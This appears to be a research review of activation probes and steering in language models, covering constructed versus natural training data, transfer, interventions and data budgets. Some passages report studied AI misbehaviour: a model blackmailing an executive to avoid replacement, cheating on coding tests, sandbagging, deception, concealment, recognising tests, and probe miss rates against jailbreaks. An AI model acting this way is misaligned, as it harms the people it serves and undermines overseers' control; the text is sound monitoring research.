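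Some of the difference arises because texts with emotion words are easier to classify. Probes fitted to them reached 0.999 or 1.000 on their own kind of text, compared with 0.933–0.989 for probes fitted to the vignettes. In the loss columns, which allow for this, the vignettes' advantage falls to about 5 or 6 points in the 1B models and mostly disappears in the larger ones. The paper also gives slightly lower transfer scores for the 8B models in another comparison, which would leave an advantage of 2 or 3 points there. So there is decent evidence that emotion words mislead probes in the small models, but not much in the larger ones.

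The experiment mainly tests what happens when a dataset lacks the most obvious lexical cues. It can't show whether natural text is better than constructed text. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all the vignettes, so they are if anything more artificial than the crowdsourced texts. The vignettes also cover three topics for each emotion (for grief, these are bereavement, a ruined career and a break-up), while the topics of the crowdsourced texts weren't controlled. This variety may explain part of the vignettes' advantage.

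Removing emotion words doesn't remove every lexical cue. Keeman checked the vignettes against lists of 20–25 words for each of six emotions, but a list of emotion words would miss "urn", which is a strong clue to grief. A word-count classifier fitted to the vignettes and tested on the crowdsourced texts would show how much such clues contribute.

Keeman's probes also read the activation just after the word "Answer", in a prompt that asks the model to name the emotion. At that point the model is about to produce the same label for both kinds of text, so a probe that detected this label would transfer easily even if the model represented the two kinds of text differently. The prompt also includes two worked examples with emotion words, but removing them hardly changed the results in the one model where Keeman tried it.

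In a simpler task, Keeman's probes distinguished emotional vignettes from neutral texts on the same topics almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.999. The emotional texts were also more vivid, so Keeman applied the fitted probe to 24 detailed but neutral stories. It classified none of them as emotional and assigned that label an average probability of 0.04. Detail alone therefore doesn't explain the high AUROCs, though a probe that detected upsetting or exciting subject matter would also pass this test.

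In four of the six models, activations clustered more by dataset than by emotion, but probes still transferred between the datasets. Two datasets can occupy different regions of activation space while emotion varies along roughly the same directions in both. The distance between them is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer.

### Synthetic conversations and real ones

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest case for constructed training data. It trains probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote all of the roughly 8,000 training examples.

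When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for examples of high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words. They therefore had it first invent pairs of situations, varying the subject, the people involved and the kind of harm. It then wrote a message for each situation, in one of four languages and in different tones, lengths and formats. In one pair, a resident of a coastal town asks how to stop a chemical plant from dumping waste, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The researchers also removed the examples that depended most on giveaway words. A classifier using only word counts labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, so vocabulary was a strong cue, at least before this filtering.

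They tested the probes on six other datasets. Five contain natural text:

- conversations with a chatbot about harmful requests
- medical reports
- conversations between doctors and patients
- social media posts, many of them about mental health
- prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies

The other dataset, ToolACE, consists of synthetic interactions with software tools. The main probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The same kind of probe reached 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, so the transfer doesn't require a very large model.

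Each AUROC compares conversations within one dataset, so differences between the datasets can't explain these scores. Training vocabulary doesn't explain them either, because a word-frequency classifier fitted to the same synthetic examples did much worse on the test sets. This is a better control than checking the training data alone because it measures how well the word cues transfer.

The variety in the training data may have helped the probes transfer. McKenzie and colleagues also fitted probes to only one language, tone, length or format and tested them on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. But GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test text in these comparisons. McKenzie and colleagues also didn't train a probe on one fixed template and test it on the real datasets, so their results don't show how much of the transfer depends on the variety.

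GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers discarded conversations it rated as ambiguous. The result therefore shows that the probe agrees with GPT-4o about fairly clear cases, but a deployed probe would also have to score the ambiguous ones. The labels seem reasonable, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time in a sample of 20 conversations per dataset.

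The probes also had weaknesses despite their average score of 0.916. With thresholds set to flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier found 55%. The probes did worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers on the social media posts, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers removed "emergency". It could also miss prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

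McKenzie and colleagues improved the probe by adding as few as 32 examples from the kind of data it would monitor, so part of the remaining error came from the change in data source. Their experiment shows that constructed data can be good enough, but they didn't test probes fitted to real conversations on the synthetic ones, so it remains unknown whether the reverse direction would have worked better.

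### Real queries with invented emergencies

Natural text sometimes contains too few positive examples to train on. Among 79,658 different searches on a Czech cancer centre's website, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (*CG-Probes*, 2026) identified only 28 that described a medical emergency and two that expressed suicidal intent.

Three scales, defined with oncologists, are each scored from 0 to 2. Medical urgency measures how soon a reported symptom needs attention, and psychological urgency ranges from no distress to suicidal intent. Topic sensitivity measures how distressing the subject is, regardless of tone, so a question about cancer recurrence scores higher than one about parking.

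For the two urgency scales, a language model rewrote harmless real queries as urgent ones while keeping their topic, length and style. A second model graded each rewrite without knowing the intended grade. The researchers kept only the rewrites whose intended grade it confirmed, which was at least 90% of them on both scales. They then took the difference between each urgent query and its harmless partner. When an urgent query had no partner, they mostly used the average of the harmless queries on the same topic.

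The data for topic sensitivity included only real queries. These were unpaired, and 82% of the sensitive ones were compared with a single overall average of the lowest-graded queries, which were administrative. The sensitive queries therefore differed from this average in topic as well as in sensitivity.

The vectors came from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, rather than from inside a chat model. The researchers tested the directions on 90 real queries that two oncologists had graded. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

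| Scale | Positive training examples | Probe | Two open-weight language models | Agreement between oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Mostly rewritten queries | 0.65 | 0.64 and 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Psychological urgency | Mostly rewritten queries | 0.81 | 0.76 and 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Topic sensitivity | Real queries only | 0.49 | 0.83 and 0.67 | 0.82 |

Topic sensitivity, the only scale with entirely natural training data, had the worst probe. A query's topic explained 81% of the variation in its sensitivity score, compared with 12% and 22% for the urgency scales. Řeháček and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity direction mostly separates clinical queries from administrative ones, and they attribute this to the lack of paired training examples. That is plausible, but the scales differ in more than their training data. Sensitivity is a property of the topic, so it should vary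 more with topic than urgency does, and it may be harder to capture with one direction regardless of the training data.

The good results for urgency are also somewhat optimistic, because Řeháček and colleagues tried 13 combinations of embedding model and instruction and chose the best for each scale using the same 90 real queries. This choice mattered a lot, since results ranged from 0.21 to 0.65 for medical urgency and from 0.09 to 0.81 for psychological urgency. The queries also contained only two real expressions of suicidal intent, so the 0.81 mostly reflects how well the probe separates distress from its absence. The study can't show whether a direction fitted to invented suicidal queries reliably finds real ones.

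### Isolated words in running text

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* shows that the same direction can transfer in one layer but fail to transfer in another. The concept is whether a model recognises a word that has been split into several tokens. For example, Llama 2 7B normally receives "poor" as one token. If researchers split it into "po" and "or", the model combines the pieces successfully, but it fails to combine "err" and "or" into "error".

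The researchers compared the late-layer activation at the last piece of a split word with the activation for the whole word. They labeled the most similar fifth of the words positive and the least similar fifth negative, and left out the rest, which makes the classes easier to separate. They then fitted a difference-of-means probe to words shown alone and applied it to held-out words in Wikipedia sentences.

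The AUROC of 0.91 in Llama 2 7B comes from layer 2, where a direction fitted to words in sentences reached 0.97. The researchers repeated the experiment in 11 other models, each at the early layer where the pieces have mostly combined. The score on Wikipedia sentences differed from the score on isolated words by at most 0.04, and the median difference was 0.004.

In deeper layers, the direction from isolated words became less accurate on sentences. Its AUROC dropped below 0.7 in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, but stayed above 0.8 in GPT-J and Gemma-2-2B. Directions fitted to words in sentences still worked well, so the information was still present, but along a different direction. The paper's explanation is that in early layers the activation at the word's last token contains little of the surrounding sentence, so it resembles the activation for an isolated word, and that later layers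 add more of the sentence.

Truth directions showed the opposite pattern in the studies by Marks and Tegmark and by Poulis and colleagues, becoming more general in deeper layers. This makes sense if the model has to combine a whole statement before it can represent whether the statement is true, whereas it can combine the pieces of a word almost immediately. The best layer for constructed examples may not be the best for natural text, so someone who wants to use constructed examples to find a direction for natural text should test the transfer at every layer.

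This experiment took its sentences from Wikipedia, but not the unusual splits. The result shows that a direction can still work when natural context is added, which is an easier test than changing how the concept itself appears.

### A direction that the probe didn't choose

Researchers have disagreed about transfer since the early work on truth probes. McKenzie and colleagues note that Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that truth probes from the previous year failed simple tests of generalisation, while other studies from 2023 and 2024 found probes that worked well on new kinds of data. Transfer can fail because the training activations don't contain a direction that works on both datasets, or because they contain one that the fitting method didn't select.

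Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to separate these causes. They fitted probes to role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B was either honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). The AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes fitted directly to the test datasets reached 0.87–0.95, so the information was available in the model's activations. All four datasets are constructed, so the experiment tests transfer between scenarios rather than to natural text.

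Yoo and Skapars then found the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most, known as principal components. They used labels from the test datasets to search for small sets of components that made a probe transfer well, but they fit the probe's weights only to the role-playing data. The score on the harder insider-trading dataset rose from 0.706 to 0.929 with about 15 components, and the sandbagging score rose from 0.606 to 0.832 with about 14.

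The role-playing data therefore contained enough information to fit a much better probe. The ordinary probe gave too much weight to components that helped only on role-playing. Keeping only the components it weighted most gave about the same transfer as using all of them, so its weights didn't show which components would transfer.

Researchers most need transfer when they have no labels from the test data, so Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing the components without those labels. A language model read the role-playing examples at the two ends of each component and rated how general the contrast seemed. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components raised the two scores to 0.881 and 0.662. The first gain is large, but the second is only a quarter of the possible improvement, and both come from one model and one training dataset.

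### Successes and failures

The table brings together the main results. It uses the measures from each study, so the numbers in different rows aren't always comparable.

| Study | Fitted to | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merzouk and colleagues | Natural-language tasks | Counting | Beat a constant guess in 10 of 18 cases |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Counting | Natural-language tasks | Beat a constant guess in 0 of 22 cases |
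| Keeman | Crowdsourced texts with emotion words | Vignettes without them | AUROC 0.81–0.94 |
| Keeman | Vignettes without emotion words | Crowdsourced texts with them | AUROC 0.92–0.96 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Conversations written by GPT-4o | Five natural datasets and one synthetic | Average AUROC 0.916 |
| Řeháček and colleagues | Real queries and urgent rewrites | Real queries | Kappa 0.65 and 0.81 |
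| Řeháček and colleagues | Real queries on different topics | Real queries | Kappa 0.49 |
| *Inside the LLM Word Factory* | Isolated words | Words in Wikipedia sentences | AUROC 0.91 in layer 2, lower in later layers |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-playing scenarios | Other deception scenarios | AUROC 0.61–0.87 |

Whether the training text was natural doesn't predict which probes transferred. For most of the weaker probes, some feature predicted the label in training but disappeared or changed its meaning in the test. For the counting probes it was probably a number, for Keeman's smaller models it was emotion words, and for topic sensitivity it was the difference between clinical and administrative queries. One study removed such a feature by using natural text, and another did so by careful rewriting.

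The variety of the training data also seems to matter. GPT-4o's conversations covered many subjects and formats, and OpenThoughts transferred to counting better than the larger but more uniform GSM8K. The evaluation direction also fits this pattern. It came from 16 matched pairs that all made the same contrast, and it failed on real chats in the tests by Donnelly and colleagues. But variety alone isn't enough. The real queries used to find the topic-sensitivity direction covered hundreds of topics, but the label could be inferred from the topic.

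A probe can transfer by relying on a shortcut that both kinds of text share. Real and invented emergencies may well use the same vocabulary, so a probe that detects only that vocabulary would transfer between them. A surface baseline trained on one kind of text and tested on the other, like the one McKenzie and colleagues used, can help check for this.

These studies also differ in concept, model, dataset size and measure, so comparing them can't separate the effect of naturalness from the effect of variety. Researchers could separate the two by fitting probes for one concept to four training sets of equal size: one template, many kinds of constructed text, one natural source and many natural sources. They could then test all four probes on natural and constructed text absent from all four sets. If the probes trained on the two varied sets did about equally well, and both beat the probes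 trained on the narrow ones, variety would matter more than where the text came from.

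## Checking whether the model uses the direction

A direction can pass every held-out test and still have no effect on what the model writes, because the model may not use the information that the probe detects. Similarly, the echo in a recorded lecture may reveal the size of the room even though the lecturer ignored the echo. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the direction.

### Properties that a model doesn't need

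In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied in this data, so it couldn't help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on a separate set of sentences.

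The probes worked about equally well whether or not tense had varied in the networks' training data. In one type of network, probe accuracy was 82.8% after the network trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% after it trained on the same number of mixed sentences. Guessing would give 50%. Further experiments replaced tense with whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. Across all three properties and four types of network, the accuracies never differed by more than 3 percentage points.

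Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%, but it was still above chance and still about the same for networks that had seen only the past tense.

In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used the task of determining whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less room for it.

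These networks are tiny by current standards, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the percentages may not apply to linear probes on large language models. Almost anything about a text also helps to predict some later word, so it is hard to name a property that a language model never needs. But a model may use tense to choose verb endings and ignore it when judging an argument, so the question is whether the model uses a direction for a particular behaviour.

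### Adding and removing a direction

An intervention has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and the tokens to change, and scale the direction w to length 1.
2. Run the model up to that layer and replace each chosen activation x with a changed version, x′.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers from x′.
4. Compare the output with what the model produces for the same text without the change.

Adding a direction, usually called steering, uses

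x′ = x + a·|x|·w

where |x| is the length of the activation and a sets the strength. Removing a direction uses

x′ = x − (w·x)·w

which sets the projection onto w to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. Suppose x = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), so the projection is 2. Adding with a = 0.1 gives about (2.13, 1.18) and raises the projection to 2.22. Removing gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0.

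Adding the direction to the model's activations shows whether more of it can change the output. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction, since adding a large amount can produce activations that never occur with ordinary text. Removing the direction tests this more directly. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals entirely by removing a single direction. If a behaviour survives removal, though, the model may have recovered the information from other tokens or in later layers.

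Zero can also be an unusual value. If projections onto w are normally around 50, setting them to 0 is itself a large change to the activation. Researchers can instead set the projection to its average m on neutral text, with x′ = x − (w·x − m)·w.

Testing whether a model uses a direction requires measuring the model's behaviour, not just training another probe. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) took activations from which a linear probe could predict a place's location and removed the part he could predict from static word vectors, which ignore context. In Llama-2-7B, the share of variation in latitude and longitude that the probe explained fell from 0.88 to 0.27–0.39. Removing the same amount of variation along random directions made almost no difference. This shows which part of the activations contains the information, but not whether Llama uses it to answer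 questions about geography.

### Random directions and side effects

Steering a model along any direction can change its output, so a concept direction has to have a larger effect than a random one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show how much this comparison matters in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They asked three models obscure factual questions and steered the models towards "I don't know" with a difference-of-means direction. The table gives the effects on two kinds of wrong answer.

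| Effect of steering | Model | "Unknown" direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More "I don't know" replies where the model had guessed inconsistently | Llama | +44 points | +7 points |
| | Qwen | +30 points | +9 points |
| | Gemma | +18 points | +1 point |
| Errors corrected where another attempt had been right | Llama | 11% | 6% |
| | Qwen | 3% | 6% |
| | Gemma | 3% | 9% |

The direction clearly increased how often the models' responses were some form of "I don't know." It also corrected some errors, but random directions corrected about as many, so the corrections don't show that it helped the models recall facts. In those cases, the right and wrong answers probably had such similar probabilities that a push in any direction could change the output.

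This comparison is fair only if both directions disturb the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker measured the disturbance on neutral sentences from Wikipedia as

K = average over sentences of Σ p(v)·log(p(v)/p′(v))

where p(v) is the probability of the next token v without the intervention and p′(v) is its probability with it. If the model gives two words equal probability and the push changes this to 53% and 47%, K is about 0.002. Their main experiments used values from 0.0013 to 0.0028, and they compared all directions at the same K.

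Two directions with equal effects on neutral sentences can still disrupt the task by different amounts. Checking whether the steered answers remain fluent and whether the model still answers unrelated questions correctly can help detect this. Random directions are a fairly weak control because they usually overlap little with the few directions along which activations vary most. Directions from scrambled or irrelevant contrasts, as in the work on evaluation awareness, are stricter controls.

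### Interventions on natural text

If the test prompts share wording with the training template, an intervention can appear to act on the concept when it is acting on that wording. Natural prompts remove some of this overlap. The sentiment directions found by Tigges and colleagues reversed far fewer classifications on real reviews than on templates. Marks and Tegmark tested all their truth interventions on templated translations, so their results don't show what the same directions would do in ordinary conversation.

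Steering results on natural prompts can also depend on the text used to fit the directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered models on real Yelp reviews, cut to 24 words and followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift towards positive words. They fitted the directions once to longer extracts from reviews and once to the shortened prompts. This choice changed which directions steered best, even though the reviews came from the same source. Testing several kinds of natural text is therefore safer than testing one.

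### The best probe is not the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker's main question was whether the direction that reads a concept best also changes it best. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. For each model and concept, they computed a series of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the discriminant with a constant λ added to the diagonal of the within-class covariance Σ, so a larger λ moves it towards the difference of means. They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

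In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. But steering worked best much closer to the difference of means, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. At ten depths in each model, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 cases.

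The size of the gap depended on the concept and the text. This table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a share of the effect of the difference of means. "Matched" means that the researchers fitted the directions and steered the model on texts in the same format.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
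| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The 1.30 for Gemma is mostly due to the difference of means having a weaker effect. Matching the texts required dropping an instruction from the prompt, which reduced that effect from 0.56 to 0.19.

Geometry explains most of the pattern. The direction at λ = τ had a cosine similarity of only 0.25–0.46 with the difference of means, so most of the push was in other directions. At the same K, the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which wasn't enough to compensate.

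Directions also transferred between models less reliably for steering than for probing. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's and used them to transfer directions. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe, while transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect. Some of the steering loss may come from errors in the maps.

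The study covers three models and tests addition and rotation, but not removal. It measures shifts in probabilities, which don't always change the model's answer. Still, its results are a good reason not to choose a steering direction by its held-out AUROC. Among these candidates, doing so would usually have meant picking a worse steering direction over the better one.

### Anthropic's emotion vectors

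Anthropic's study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most extensive attempt to take directions from constructed text and check them in other settings. Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

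Each emotion vector was calculated by averaging the model's activations over that emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracting the average over all emotions. The main directions along which activations varied on neutral dialogues were then removed from these vectors. This reduces the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

The researchers checked the vectors on large collections of documents and chats, and the highest-scoring passages illustrated the expected emotions. Reading top-scoring passages misled people in the BERT experiments, but here the researchers had named each emotion beforehand, which left less room to invent a pattern afterwards.

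The same check exposed a failure in another probe. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to know whether the model keeps track of a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained a probe on model-written dialogues to distinguish 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, it was right 39–83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. On natural documents, its scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. They concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of its training data.

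Adding the story vectors to the model's activations, or subtracting them, tests whether they affect behaviour. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass. For the results in this table, the added or subtracted vectors were 5% of the typical length of an activation.

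| Change to the activations | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These effects are large, and the coding task has little in common with the stories. Results for other emotions make it less likely that adding just any vector would have the same effects. For example, adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail. Vectors for other emotions are a fairly demanding control because they come from the same stories and the same procedure.

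The steering results come from prompts that researchers designed as tests, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary conversations. The blackmail figures also come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

### Do the vectors represent emotions?

Barenholtz questions whether good detection shows that a model represents emotions. Anthropic didn't release its stories, so he used 709 that another researcher had generated for 12 emotions with Anthropic's prompt. Averages of static word vectors distinguished each emotion from the others with AUROCs of 0.84–0.88. Even the vector for the emotion word alone reached 0.75–0.80, although the stories avoided that word. Like Keeman's vignettes, the stories contain other words that indicate the emotion.

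Sofroniew and colleagues had themselves expected simple word vectors to show a similar arrangement of emotions. But other results are harder to explain with vocabulary. The "terrified" vector was more active in late layers when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg, although only one digit had changed. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test such cases and that his argument doesn't cover the steering results.

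Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises an objection that does apply to steering. The method can recover only the part of the model's representation that correlates with the 171 human categories. The model might instead represent situations, such as having few options and little time. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector for desperation would partly align with the model's representation of the situation. The method would miss any part of that representation perpendicular to all 171 vectors.

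A simple calculation shows why successful steering doesn't answer this. Suppose that blackmail depends only on the activation's projection onto u, the direction for "few options and little time". Adding a·v, where v is the desperation vector, changes that projection by

a·(v·u)

If v·u is 0.3, pushing along v has 30% of the effect of pushing equally hard along u. So the desperation vector would increase blackmail even if the model had no separate representation of desperation. The steering results are strong evidence that the vectors overlap with something the model uses, but much weaker evidence that "desperation" is the right name for it.

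Peiris also argues that a real desperation vector should produce visibly desperate behaviour, but the steered model cheated on the coding task without any sign of emotion. This argument is less convincing because the same vector made the model's reasoning frantic in the blackmail scenario, where it described threatening the executive as its only chance to survive. People also sometimes act from desperation without showing it.

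Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on episodes in which a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, concealed what it was doing. According to Peiris, Anthropic's published analysis of those episodes used sparse-autoencoder features and reported no emotion probes. If the features for concealment were active while the emotion probe readings did not change, the 171 vectors would be missing something important. But that result wouldn't show what the desperation vector represents in the blackmail scenario.

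To test Peiris's explanation, researchers could write stories in which desperation and lack of options vary independently, including calm characters with no way out and desperate ones with plenty of options. They could fit a direction to each, remove from each direction its component along the other, and steer with what remains at the same K. If what remained of the desperation direction still increased blackmail and what remained of the other didn't, Peiris's explanation would be much less plausible.

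Replacing the stories with real conversations wouldn't avoid the objection, because someone would still have to decide which conversations to label as desperate. Testing a vector on natural text can show that it responds to the wrong things, but not which categories the model uses in its own representations.

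## How much data of each kind to collect

How much of each kind of data to collect depends on the budget. Generated examples take little work to produce and are easy to control. Natural examples cover more situations but take more work to find and label, and privacy rules may limit who can read them. The rarer the concept, the more text a researcher has to screen. If it appears in one conversation in 1,000, finding 100 natural examples requires screening about 100,000 conversations, whereas a language model can write 100 examples in minutes.

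### How many generated examples a probe needs

Checkervarty measured this for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The first two have four test sets each and the third has six, with 6,462 conversations in all. Four language models wrote the training data. They used either a general prompt that defined the concept or a detailed one that also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty then fitted probes to between 10 and 590 of these examples, mainly on Gemma-3-27B, and fitted a curve to the results:

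AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size m is the number of examples that gives half the total improvement. If k is 1, a probe needs 4m examples for 80% of the improvement and 9m for 90%.

The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. With detailed prompts, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02 for high-stakes situations and 0.06 for harmful replies, but by 0.08–0.21 for instruction-following. The three concepts ranked in a similar order on three smaller models, although probes on the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, hardly learned instruction-following.

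Differences between test sets accounted for 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a log scale), mostly because the test sets covered different concepts. The generator, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for under 10%. About half of the variation was unexplained, and for a third of the curves the uncertainty in half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. The difference between the concepts is therefore more reliable than any single half-gain size.

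The probes also needed more data than these numbers suggest. Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by checking it on 290 to 1,908 labelled examples from the same sources as the test sets. Someone with only 80 generated examples might get a worse probe.

### How far one kind of conversation covers another

Instruction-following might need more data because each kind of failure is hard to learn, or because learning one kind doesn't help with the others. In one kind, the assistant refuses a harmless question. In another, it repeats its answer to the previous question, and in a third it contradicts a document that the user supplied. Checkervarty separated the two explanations by training probes on one kind at a time, on all kinds together, and on all kinds except the one in the test. This gives three coverage statistics:

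- R is the half-gain size with mixed training data divided by the half-gain size with only the tested kind. It is 1 if all kinds are interchangeable, and equals the number of kinds if none helps with any other.
- G is the improvement from training on all the other kinds, as a share of the improvement from training on everything.
- T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

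The table gives medians, first for generated training examples and then for real ones.

| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind only | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 / 12 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 7 / 9 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | 11 / 17 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

Each kind of example needs a similar number of its own examples whatever the concept, about 7 to 11 generated ones, but the concepts differ in coverage, or how well a probe trained on one kind does on others. A probe trained on dangerous surgery does well on dangerous tool use, but one trained on needless refusals does much worse on contradicted documents. In the generated data, Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other two concepts to coverage, compared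 with 66% in the real data.

These results measure monitoring accuracy and don't show that the probes recovered the model's own concept. For each of the three concepts, the difference-of-means directions for different kinds were nearly perpendicular. For high-stakes situations, a direction from one kind still classified generated examples of the other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95. The differences between these directions matter to a researcher who wants to know which one the model uses, but not to one who only wants a good monitor.

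### What generated examples lacked

Real and generated examples had similar half-gain sizes but different final levels. When the training data was real and of the same kind as the test data, the fitted curves approached an AUROC of 0.99–1.00 on every test set. With generated data of the same kind, the median levels were 0.84–0.96. More generated examples of the same kind wouldn't close this gap, but a better prompt might. In a separate experiment, a language model wrote five prompts for each of six test sets, and the AUROC after 590 examples differed by as much as 0.23 between prompts for the same set. That model had read the test examples, though, so its best prompts may be better than a researcher could write without seeing them.

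Many of the "real" examples of harmful replies and instruction-following are constructed pairs, some with template refusals or paraphrased replies. They come from the same sources as the test examples, which may explain much of their advantage. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of matching the test source than for the value of natural text.

Checkervarty also proposes a rule for estimating R from the number of kinds, K, before collecting a full dataset:

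R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The rule gives 1 when transfer is perfect and K when transfer is no better than chance. The rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real data and 8 of 13 with generated data.

For instruction-following, K is 6. With real data, the rule gives an R of 5.1, and multiplying by 17 examples per kind gives a half-gain size of 87, close to the measured median of 75. With generated data, R is 3.0 and the number of examples per kind is 11, which gives a half-gain size of 33, but the measured median was 117. The rule can therefore lead a researcher who has only generated data to collect far too few examples, perhaps because different kinds of conversation are more alike when a language model writes them than they are in real data.

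### What broke the probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the ordinary negative examples in their training data came from Gemini's training data and from user traffic, from which Google removed personal information. Security experts selected the short attacks and some harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Without the harmless questions, a probe could do well just by distinguishing the experts' examples from user traffic.

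The table shows the share of attacks that four probes missed. Long prompts typically contained over 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

| Probe | Long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
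| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling windows, trained on short prompts | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Adding long prompts to its training data almost eliminated missed attacks in long prompts, but false alarms on ordinary long prompts rose from 0% to 1.2%, and training became 22 times as expensive. A rolling-window probe did nearly as well without any long training prompts. It averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, so the surrounding code doesn't dilute a short attack. In this case, changing the probe was much cheaper than collecting and processing more data.

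Even with diverse training data, the probes in the last two rows missed more than a quarter of the test attacks that develop over several turns. The paper lists only 41 such attacks among its 3,175 training examples. It concludes that broad generalisation requires diverse training data, but its main comparison doesn't include a probe trained without those 41, so it doesn't show how much they helped or whether 400 would have been enough.

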